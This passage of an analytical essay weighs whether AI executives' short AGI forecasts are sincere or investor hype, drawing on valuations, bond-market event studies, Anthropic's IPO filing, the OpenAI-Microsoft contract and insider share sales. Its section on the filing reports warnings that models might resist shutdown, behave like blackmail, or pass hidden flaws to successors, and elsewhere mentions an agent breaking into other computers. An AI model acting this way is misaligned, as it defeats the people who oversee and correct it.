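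An investor can put a high value on a business like that without any view on AGI. In the earlier example, an investor who gave AGI a 5 percent chance valued the company at $630 billion. If growing sales doubled the value of its ordinary business to $800 billion and he still gave AGI a 5 percent chance, he would now pay 0.95 × 800 + 0.05 × 5,000 = $1,010 billion. Doubling his estimate of the chance of AGI would have raised the price by less. Someone who sees only the higher price can't tell whether investors raised their estimate of the ordinary business, of the chance of AGI, or of both.

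Revenue explains some companies' funding better than others'. Alberto wrote that OpenAI had lower revenue than Anthropic and no profit in sight, so its investors were relying more on the future. Before about 2023 neither company had much to sell, so investors must have been paying almost entirely for expectations, though they could have been expecting a good chatbot business.

Critics could reply that revenue depends on the forecasts too, and some managers who hear that AI will soon match their staff probably do sign contracts to avoid being left behind. But customers also consider cost. According to Alberto, Microsoft was cancelling its licences for Anthropic's programming tool because it cost too much, and Uber was limiting employees to $1,500 a month of use for each AI coding tool. A forecast of AGI may win a first contract, but a customer who has used the product for a year can judge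 it from experience.

A better test would compare companies with similar sales and growth whose leaders give different timelines for AGI. If short timelines attract investment, investors should pay more per dollar of revenue for the companies whose leaders predict AGI sooner. There are so few leading developers that this comparison could only be suggestive.

### When spending becomes evidence for the forecast

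People also cite investment as a reason to believe short timelines. Sarma and colleagues call it an "implicit forecast". They note that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and similar firms were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure. That is about 600 times what Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received over a decade. They describe this spending as "skin in the game" that earlier waves of hype lacked.

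But they add that the firms that invest most often have the earliest forecasts, which makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a reader puts the odds of AGI by 2030 at one to four, or 20 percent, and a developer's forecast doubles them to one to two, or 33 percent. She then learns of huge spending on AI. If the spenders reached their view separately, this would triple her odds to three to two, or 60 percent. If they spent only because they believed the same forecast, the spending is no new evidence and she should stay at 33 percent.

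An attempt to derive a growth forecast from spending shows how easily the two get mixed. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $150 billion in 2023 and $381 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026. They estimate that the AI industry would have to become about 2.7 times more productive for the spending planned up to 2027 to break even. This alone would add a total of about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030.

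Their scenarios go much higher, up to 58 points. The higher scenarios assume that further leaps in productivity may follow. Wachter and Wachter justify this partly by citing the industry's own forecasts, so the 58 points are not independent support for those forecasts. Even the 5 points depend on the assumption that firms invest sensibly. If a firm overbuilt because it believed hype, the model would count its mistake as knowledge of a coming boom.

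Spending that a forecast helps to fund can also be cited as evidence for the forecast. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five firms will spend $1,090 billion in 2027, of which $285 billion is Amazon's. They base Amazon's figure partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts of computing built on Amazon's own chips. The developers must pay for that computing out of revenue or with investors' money. To the extent that they use investors' money, a forecast that helps Anthropic raise funds also helps pay for Amazon's data centres, which an analyst may then cite as a sign that the forecast is right.

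Firms may also have reasons to spend that have little to do with when they expect AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a company may invest because a rival reaching AGI first would be catastrophic for it, even if it thinks that unlikely. They add that a few very rich companies have few other attractive ways to invest so much cash. If either is the main reason, the spending is poor evidence that timelines are short or that short forecasts deceived anyone.

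### What interest rates suggest about belief in AGI

Economists have looked for investors' beliefs about AGI in a market that has no direct connection with AI companies. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the theory that interest rates depend on how people expect their lives to change. In its simplest form,

r ≈ ρ + γg + d

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in what they can consume, γ measures how much less an extra dollar matters to them as they get richer, and d is the yearly chance that they won't be around to spend the money.

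Suppose impatience is 1 percent, γ is 2 and expected growth is 1 percent. The interest rate is then 3 percent. If people come to expect AI to raise growth to 3 percent, they see less point in saving for a future in which they will be rich anyway, and the rate rises to 7 percent. If they instead expect a 2 percent chance each year that AI will kill everyone, they also see less point in saving, and the rate rises to 5 percent. Belief in short timelines should therefore raise long-term rates whether people expect faster growth or extinction.

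Interest rates for the next thirty to fifty years were low when Chow and colleagues made the argument. They concluded that either AGI is a long way off and investors know it, or it will come much sooner than investors expect. Neither possibility fits the premise that investors believe developers too much, since most investors either don't believe the forecasts at all or should believe them more.

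That is a serious problem for the critics' argument but not a decisive one, because the investors who set government bond prices are mostly not the ones who fund AI companies. If one in a hundred investors expected AGI by 2030 and put all their money into AI, bond prices would hardly move, and developers might still have all the money they could use.

The theory is also in dispute. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, who models an economy with unequal wealth. In his baseline case, AI that can automate most human labour raises growth from 2 percent to 11 percent. Under the simple formula with γ at 2, interest rates would rise by 18 percentage points. In Maresca's model, however, the rate on safe loans falls to almost zero, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to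 more than 20 percent. If he is right, we can infer little from low rates about whether investors expect AGI, and the argument from bonds is much weaker in either direction.

### Bond prices when new models come out

Because so much else affects interest rates, their movements around AI news are more informative. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures these movements with an event study, which tracks how prices change in a short window around a piece of news. The July 2026 revision covers major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

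The study uses government bonds because they pay a fixed sum however AI companies perform. A technology share can rise because investors expect that company to earn more, even if they don't expect AGI. If the price of a government bond moves on AI news, investors have probably changed their minds about more than the earnings of AI companies.

They found that the bonds' yields, the returns buyers receive, fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities. To see whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times, each time replacing the release dates with the same number of random dates in each year. After correcting for having tested many bonds, they found that a result this extreme would come up about 4 percent of the time if releases had no effect, measuring from fifteen trading days before a release to fifteen after.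 With thirty days on each side, it would come up 13 percent of the time. A second method, which makes weaker assumptions about when companies release models, gave 8 and 15 percent. So the evidence is fairly good for the shorter window and weak for the longer one.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier on 17 of the release dates and later on the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 dates when it moved earlier. They conclude that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will transform living standards.

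The fall in yields is surprising because, in the simple formula, news that AGI is nearer should raise them. Kung and Paron call this a puzzle in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If the formula holds, the average release led investors either to expect annual consumption growth to be about 0.05 percentage points lower or to think the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance was about 0.1 points lower. Neither is an obvious response to a better AI model. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including that AI enriches people who save a lot and want safe assets, and that it makes the American government more likely to be able to pay its debts.

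Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculates from the first version of the study that releases in 2023 and 2024 together lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 3 percentage points. Investors must therefore have started with an estimate of at least 3 percent a year, or at least 26 percent over a decade, which is higher than almost anyone would have guessed from the way bond investors talk.

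Björkegren repeated the exercise with a larger set of 47 models, including 23 "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. He too found that yields fell when companies released closed models, but they rose by about as much when companies released open ones, and the effect across the whole set was close to zero. Unlike the revised study, he found no meaningful difference between releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner and releases after which they expected it later. One would most expect to see that difference if investors were reacting to the date of AGI. The two samples overlap only partly, and Björkegren warns that there is little data, so the disagreement may not last. For now, it is unclear whether the bond market is responding to AGI timelines or to something else about these companies.

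### From model releases to executives' words

Both studies measure how investors reacted to product releases, not to forecasts by Altman or Amodei. Investors could try the products themselves, and might have reacted the same way if every executive had kept silent. Earlier forecasts may also have already shaped what investors expected, so that a release that met those expectations was not news. The studies can't distinguish these cases.

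A researcher could apply the same method to forecasts by measuring share prices in the minutes or hours after an executive names a date. The first difficulty would be finding forecasts that contain new information. Anthropic has been saying 2026 or 2027 since 2024, and repeating a claim doesn't move a price that already reflects it. The researcher would therefore need forecasts that change the date, which are rare.

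Short timeline forecasts also tend to come with other news. Semafor reported that Hassabis made his remark about the singularity at the end of more than two hours of announcements about new models, agents and smart glasses. If Alphabet's shares had jumped that afternoon, nobody could have said whether the remark or the product news had caused it. For most of the period in dispute, OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price, only valuations that a few investors agreed on every several months.

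A large technology company's shares commonly move by about 2 percent in a day for many reasons, so researchers would need many events, even clean ones. If a new forecast raised the price by half a percent, a researcher using daily prices would need around 125 such forecasts, on separate days, to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Half a percent of a $1 trillion company is $5 billion, so an effect too small to detect this way could still be worth a great deal to the developer. Using prices from the minutes around a statement would help, because less unrelated news arrives in a few minutes than in a day.

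### The job forecasts that softened before the share sales

In May and June 2026, Amodei and Altman changed what they said about jobs shortly before their companies moved to sell shares. A year earlier, Amodei had said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and Altman had said that some kinds of job would be "totally, totally gone". Straight Arrow reports that Amodei told a New York conference in May that he expected AI to make people more productive rather than replace them. On 26 May, Altman said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong". Hassabis changed his forecast for AGI itself.

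| 2026 | Statement | Share sale |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis: AGI in five to ten years | None announced |
| May | Amodei: AI will raise productivity rather than replace people | Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June |
| May | Altman: fewer office jobs lost than he expected | OpenAI announced its own filing in June |
| May | Hassabis: AGI around 2030, possibly 2029 | Alphabet announced an $80 billion sale of new shares in June |
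| Later in the year | Hassabis: AGI in two to three years | |

Amodei and Altman made AI sound less disruptive just before the largest fundraising of their lives. The timing looks bad for them, but the change doesn't fit the usual charge that developers make AI sound more powerful and more imminent when they want money. Smeaton interprets both the alarming predictions and the reversals as attempts to stay in the headlines before going public. A weakness of this explanation is that it could account for any statement.

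A more careful version of the charge would separate forecasts about jobs from forecasts about AGI. Software that replaces half the junior staff sounds valuable to an employer, or to a venture fund that hopes to sell to employers. But a member of the public deciding whether to buy shares may hear the same forecast as a threat to their own job, and a politician may hear it as a reason to intervene. A strategic executive would therefore keep predicting early AGI but stop predicting unemployment. A critic could check this by collecting what Altman and Amodei said about AGI dates in the same weeks.

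There is also an innocent explanation, at least for Altman. He had expected to see job losses by 2026, didn't see them, and said so. Forecasters are supposed to admit when their forecasts miss, and critics often complain that AI executives don't. Straight Arrow cites a January 2026 World Economic Forum report which found that the effect on jobs would depend on how fast the technology and its users moved, so it was not unusual to sound less sure. This explanation fits Amodei less well, because his forecast of high unemployment had until 2030 to come true. But he forecast only what "could" happen, and he can believe that AI mostly helps workers today without having withdrawn the forecast.

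Hassabis's timeline shortened, as the usual charge predicts. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, points out that in January Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away and shouldn't become "a marketing term or for commercial gain". By May he had settled on 2030, give or take a year, and within weeks Alphabet, his parent company, announced its share sale. Alphabet was raising money this time, unlike in the winter of 2024–25, so the timing no longer favours a technical explanation.

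Hassabis's later forecast is some evidence that he wasn't exaggerating to help the share sale. An executive who exaggerates for that reason should return to a later date once the sale is over. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he instead cut his forecast again, to two or three years. Alphabet also earns most of its money from advertising, so its share price depends much less on AGI than OpenAI's or Anthropic's value does.

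A critic can run the same check on Amodei by following what he says about jobs after Anthropic's share sale. If he returns to forecasting mass unemployment although the job figures haven't changed, he will appear to have softened the forecast for the sale. The innocent explanation will look more plausible if he returns to the forecast after a wave of layoffs, or never does.

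## What developers say in private and under legal liability

A developer who exaggerates in public has reason to be more careful in a document that investors can sue over, and more candid in a message to someone she isn't trying to impress. If she gives the same dates in all three, she is less likely to be exaggerating on purpose, though she may still have talked herself into believing them.

### What US law punishes

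Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue a company if its registration statement misled them about something important, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. When a company first sells shares to the public, its registration statement is usually a Form S-1.

Courts are more lenient about forecasts than about statements of fact. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't violate Section 11 of the Securities Act merely because it turns out to be wrong. If a founder writes in an S-1 that "we believe AGI will arrive by 2029" and it doesn't, investors can't win a lawsuit just by showing that she was wrong. They could win if they found emails in which she privately expected 2040. They might also win if she believed in 2029 but left out that her own research staff had told her 2040, because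 readers would assume that her opinion had a firmer basis. A judge would be asking much the same question as the critics, which is what the speaker believed.

Courts also dismiss complaints about "puffery", which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A developer can therefore avoid much of the legal risk by leaving out the date. "AI will change everything" is probably puffery, unlike "our system will replace your accountants by June".

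In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that protects companies from private lawsuits over forecasts. It applies if the company attached meaningful warnings to the forecast, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Many courts treat either condition as enough, so good warnings can protect even a speaker who doubted what she said. But the statute excludes forecasts "made in connection with an initial public offering", and it covers only companies that already file regular reports with the regulator. Anthropic therefore had no safe harbour for its initial public offering in November 2026, though courts may still excuse a forecast that came with specific enough warnings. Now that the company is listed, the safe harbour can cover its later forecasts.

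Legal liability is a much better check on a company's boasts than on its warnings. Investors sue over risks a company left out, and hardly ever over risks it overstated, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. Companies can still be sued for describing something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. A federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet on that ground in 2021.

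The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, has brought several cases over false claims about AI. In March 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had advertised uses of AI they didn't have. In 2025 the SEC accused Albert Saniger of raising more than $42 million for his shopping app, Nate, by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors did so by hand. These cases concerned what a product could already do, which an investigator can check. Musk's promises about self-driving cars are a closer parallel to AGI forecasts. Tesla shareholders sued over them, and in 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, partly because some of the statements concerned future plans.

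### Anthropic's registration statement

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic stated its belief that AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" and have more effect than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors or the internet (NPR, *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records*, 2026). According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, the company in effect put its potential market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. If Anthropic privately expected AI to remain a programmer's assistant, it would have trouble defending that figure in court.

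But "rapidly" could mean five years or thirty. The passages that reporters quoted from the filing give no year for AGI or for what Anthropic calls "powerful AI", and reporters would be very unlikely to leave one out. In March 2025, by contrast, the company told the White House that such systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

This difference is weak evidence of deceit, because any competent lawyer would tell a client to leave the year out, whatever the client believed. Suppose a sincere company would omit the date 90 percent of the time and a cynical one 98 percent. The omission would then multiply the odds of deceit by only about 1.09. Including a date in the S-1 would have been much stronger evidence of sincerity than omitting it is of deceit.

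Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also predicted in May 2026 that there was a better than 60 percent chance an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Intelligence explosion* (2026). In its S-1, Anthropic treated this prospect partly as a danger. It warned that using AI in its own research could make its models advance faster than its safety work, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). It also said that models might pass on their flaws to later ones in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

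Anthropic went further when it amended the document on 2 November. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the company expected it might soon reach its internal threshold for sharply accelerated progress driven by AI, although none of its current models had. A Romanian account of the same report, *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* (2026), adds that Anthropic admitted it had failed to foresee earlier accelerations. The company also wrote that it didn't expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without substantial human oversight, if and when that became technically possible.

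The word "soon" is the best support for short timelines in the reported parts of the filing, because Anthropic used it where investors could sue. But it appears in a warning, and a company risks little by including a warning in an S-1. The threshold in the warning is also not AGI, and "if and when" is much less definite than Clark's forecast of 60 percent by 2028. Clark can consistently believe both, since his forecast leaves almost a 40 percent chance that it doesn't happen by then. Anthropic is also vague about dates outside legal filings. *When AI builds itself*, its history of how its staff have used AI, gives "20XX?" as the date for the stage at which models build their successors.

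Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's S-1 for his newsletter thezvi, thinks AI self-improvement is the company's core business plan. By his account, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors, under legal liability, that its success depends on AI that speeds up its own development. That makes it harder to argue that executives talk about self-improvement only on stage.

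Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down the danger. He says the S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats making AI safe as a mostly routine problem. He also says Anthropic tries in it to sound "as much as possible like a normal company".

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls Anthropic's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found that risks took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of an earlier draft of the filing, compared with 38 of 277 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic warned in the draft that models might "resist shutdown" or behave in ways "resembling blackmail".

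Both impressions can be right, because the reporters compared Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz compared it with what its own people say elsewhere. Many of those pages cover other matters, such as a dispute with the Pentagon. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. In the sentence that Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes from the filing, Anthropic says only that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society if not developed and deployed responsibly". A reader of that sentence alone might be surprised by Amodei's estimate. Legal liability does little to correct this, because investors would not be alive to sue after a catastrophe that killed them.

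Anthropic's public statements differ most from its IPO filing, the S-1, on what the company promises to do. In September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve AI, as quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will let outside evaluators in on its own initiative but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He did not make that promise conditional on what rivals do. In the S-1, the company wrote that "we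 cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", which it defines as developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) calls this kind of language "wiggle room". The disclaimer shows which of Amodei's promises the company was willing to be sued over, but it doesn't show that he is insincere, because companies routinely disclaim their goals in this way.

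Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes part of Amodei's pitch in the company's video for investors: "If we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". The quoted part is hopeful but gives no date.

Anthropic priced its offering at $83 a share on 18 November, above its planned range, and sold about 980 million shares. Trading opened the next day at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. Buyers had seen the warnings, the promises and very fast-growing sales figures, and the price doesn't show which of these persuaded them.

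### A contract that turned on AGI

Lawyers write contracts to hold up in court, so a contract that mentions AGI is harder to dismiss as publicity. OpenAI had one with Microsoft, its largest backer since 2019. Microsoft's licence covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in February 2025 that a company declaring its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The reported $100 billion profit test would have given Microsoft some protection, since OpenAI couldn't have met it just by releasing an impressive model.

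OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. An independent panel of experts would now have to confirm any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again, so that OpenAI's payments run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress.

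Microsoft's wish to keep its rights after AGI is some evidence of what it believed about AGI. Suppose it thought those rights would be worth $200 billion once AGI existed. Keeping them was then worth $2 billion if it gave AGI a 1 percent chance of arriving in time, and $40 billion if it gave AGI a 20 percent chance. But Microsoft also had to worry that OpenAI would declare AGI without having built it, and it would have wanted protection against that even if it thought real AGI was impossible.

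OpenAI's deal with Microsoft gives some reason to doubt that Altman believed his own forecast. In January 2025 he said that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. If he meant it, he later gave Microsoft what he expected to be about three years' use of an extremely valuable technology. A chief executive who doubted the forecast would have found that much easier to give away. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and it needed to restructure to raise more money. Altman may have believed his forecast and agreed anyway because OpenAI couldn't otherwise have afforded to build AGI.

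### Messages that a lawsuit made public

Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, and the dispute made many of the founders' messages public. In a July 2017 message to Musk, OpenAI's leaders predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. They also wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment could use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". They thought finding that algorithm would take another two to four years. Added together, these figures put AGI around 2023 to 2025.

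The message is evidence against the theory that OpenAI's leaders give early dates in public and later ones to each other. But Musk was OpenAI's main source of money at the time, and they were discussing how much more it would need, so the senders had a financial reason to give him an early date even in private.

An earlier email shows that the same people did consider how their public positions would look. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk that the organisation should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." This is good evidence that they would present their work to outsiders in a way that helped them hire. But the email concerns openness and gives no date for AI, and Sutskever seems to have assumed that AI was coming.

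OpenAI's leaders also thought about money in private. In a 2017 journal that the court unsealed, its president, Greg Brockman, asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at the company, recalls Brockman asking how OpenAI could raise money, though this is one man's memory of a conversation. Neither the journal entry nor Hedley's account shows when Brockman expected AGI. Someone who thinks that AGI is close and very expensive has to ask about money just as a cynic would. In December 2018 Musk, who had by then left OpenAI's board, told its leaders that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

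Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has produced no well-known message in which Altman or Brockman privately gives a much later date for AGI than in public. This is mild evidence that their public forecasts are sincere, since Musk's lawyers would have been glad to publish such a message. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the lawyers had little reason to search for timelines. People who discuss AGI every day may also seldom write down a year.

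### Forecasts from before there was much to sell

Of all the leaders, Legg has been the most consistent in his forecast date. At the end of 2011, when DeepMind was a year old and already needed investors, he wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI around 2028. But he wrote that he was leaving his prediction unchanged "once again", so he had held it before that post. In a 2023 interview he still gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028, and said he had come to this view around 2001, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

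If Legg had adjusted his forecast to suit his business, it would probably have moved as DeepMind looked for funding, sold itself to Google and began competing with OpenAI. Its steadiness fits a selection effect better, since he seems to have expected AGI early and then founded a company to build it. Keeping the same date for two decades could reflect early insight or a failure to take in new evidence, so it doesn't show that he is right. Legg's steadiness also doesn't rule out that Hassabis, whose dates have moved, adjusted his to suit the business.

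Amodei's early statements were more about the dangers of AI than about when it would arrive. The October 2013 debate that Alexander cites was a long discussion of strategy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on the risks of superintelligent AI. Amodei was then a biophysicist with no AI company to promote, but he could be exaggerating now even though he was sincere then.

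Amodei says he has changed how he talks about AI. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he calls himself "one of the most bullish about AI capabilities improving very fast" and says he has wanted to say so "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful systems got closer. Meanwhile, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. He could be speaking up more because his fears are coming true or because he has a growing company to promote.

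Amodei may also have a personal reason to hope AI arrives early. His father died of a disease that later became curable, and Amodei often talks about AI speeding up medicine. Such hopes can bias a forecast as easily as money can, but someone looking only for financial motives would miss them.

### Giving up shares and selling them

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected to lose his shares, which made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the condition and he kept his shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested.

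Coxon left only weeks before the share offering, so some people suspected a stunt. The website The State of AI calls this implausible, because no bank running a huge share sale wants such a headline about its client, and companies spend money to suppress messages like that.

People who expect a catastrophe lose less by giving up shares. In a hypothetical example, if Coxon thought there was a 30 percent chance that nobody would be alive to spend the money, shares worth $2 million to a colleague would be worth $1.4 million to him. That is still a lot to give up for a belief he didn't hold. Both men showed that they feared AI or distrusted its developers, but they didn't stake anything on a particular year. Neither of them runs a company, so we can't simply assume that Altman and Amodei are sincere too. The two men do show that some staff at these companies believed what they said about powerful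 AI, which would be surprising if executives had invented the whole idea for investors.

Other insiders have sold shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion worth to investors, although the company had authorised sales of more than $10 billion. In Anthropic's offering, existing shareholders sold roughly 24 million shares, worth about $2 billion, and the company issued the rest of the 980 million shares offered.

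Critics can reasonably ask why anyone would sell shares in a company that is about to build AGI. One answer is that it is dangerous to keep all one's wealth in a single company, even a very promising one. Suppose an employee thinks that her shares have an even chance of becoming five times as valuable or worthless. On average she expects them to be worth two and a half times as much. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for gamblers and investors who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run, gives the share of her wealth that she should leave in the company:

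0.5 − 0.5/4 = 0.375

The first 0.5 is her chance of winning, the second is her chance of losing, and 4 is her profit on each dollar if she wins. If everything she owns is in the company, she should sell more than 60 percent of it, even though she is extremely optimistic. Selling 10 percent is therefore very weak evidence of what she believes about timelines. If a founder sold nearly everything while predicting AGI within two years, the sale would be much harder to reconcile with the forecast.

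Founders who keep their shares don't necessarily prove anything either, because they may not be allowed to sell. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's co-founders have to hold theirs for up to 365 days after the listing. This restriction could last until November 2027, near the end of the period in which Anthropic told the White House it expected powerful AI. If the company sticks to that forecast, its founders will have little chance to sell before everyone can see how accurate the forecast is proving. Other insiders have more freedom. About 3.6 billion shares, more than a quarter of the total, can be sold earlier, and employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day.

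Anthropic has also made enormous bets as a company. In its amended filing of 10 November, it disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, Observer reports. Of this, $70.7 billion is due by the end of September 2027. Mowshowitz quotes a report that most of Anthropic's cloud contracts can't be cancelled. A company that privately expected AI to stall would be reckless to make such commitments. But they would also make sense for a company that expected demand for ordinary AI products to grow fast, and many of the payments run until 2045, so they don't reveal when Anthropic expects AGI. If the bet fails, people who bought the shares will bear part of the loss.

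OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026. According to NPR, Altman called a listing that year "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety. The decision could be a real sacrifice by someone who takes the danger seriously. But share prices were swinging sharply that autumn, and other companies were postponing their offerings for that reason alone.

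## Whether warnings of danger are also advertising

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was not a marketing stunt. The warning is also a short timeline forecast, since it assumes that somebody will build far more capable AI within about four years. Critics answered that such warnings help to sell the product, whatever Coxon intended.

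Some critics call warnings that also advertise "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", according to Richard Seymour's essay in Jacobin, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Under this definition the critic's motive doesn't matter, because someone who truly fears a product but accepts its maker's account of how powerful it is can still help sell it. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for exaggerated self-criticism that companies use to show off their technology, which would hardly include an honest warning.

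Applied to AI developers, the argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who says that an AI system could end humanity implies that it is, or soon will be, extremely powerful.
2. Power attracts customers and investors.
3. The warning therefore attracts customers and investors.
4. Companies issue the warnings in order to attract them.

The first step is mostly sound, although the warnings usually concern future systems and customers can buy only current ones. The second is weaker, because customers want power that they can control. Part of the fear is that AI will do things nobody asked for, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is very capable but can't be trusted with a customer's work. The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because a developer can benefit from a warning, as from any other forecast, without having made it for that reason.

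### The dispute of September 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on Tuesday 8 September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work (making AI systems do what people intend), supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. On Friday, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. On Saturday, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. According to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, he also promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic.

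Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* reports that Amodei's reasons included recent security incidents and AI systems' growing ability to help build their successors. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported pacing, while Huang and Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

Many people found the timing suspicious because Anthropic's share sale was so close. If Anthropic wanted publicity that autumn, the gun-jumping rules probably made an essay about the dangers of a whole industry less risky before a share sale than a boast about next year's products. But Amodei was also responding to a resignation, and he presumably hadn't chosen its date.

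OpenAI's decision to put off its share sale fits the advertising theory less well, since a company that uses fear to sell shares should sell them while people are afraid. OpenAI had filed confidentially in June but left the timing open, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Hits The Brakes On 2026 IPO As Altman Sounds Safety Alarm*. Altman cited safety and said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that weren't obviously in its shareholders' interest.

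Ma notes that the New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027, largely because SpaceX's shares had jumped after their listing and then quickly fallen. Altman gave safety as the reason eleven weeks later. Both reasons may have counted, but the earlier report makes the delay weaker evidence that OpenAI gave up money for safety. OpenAI could also keep raising money privately.

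### Three critics who disagree with one another

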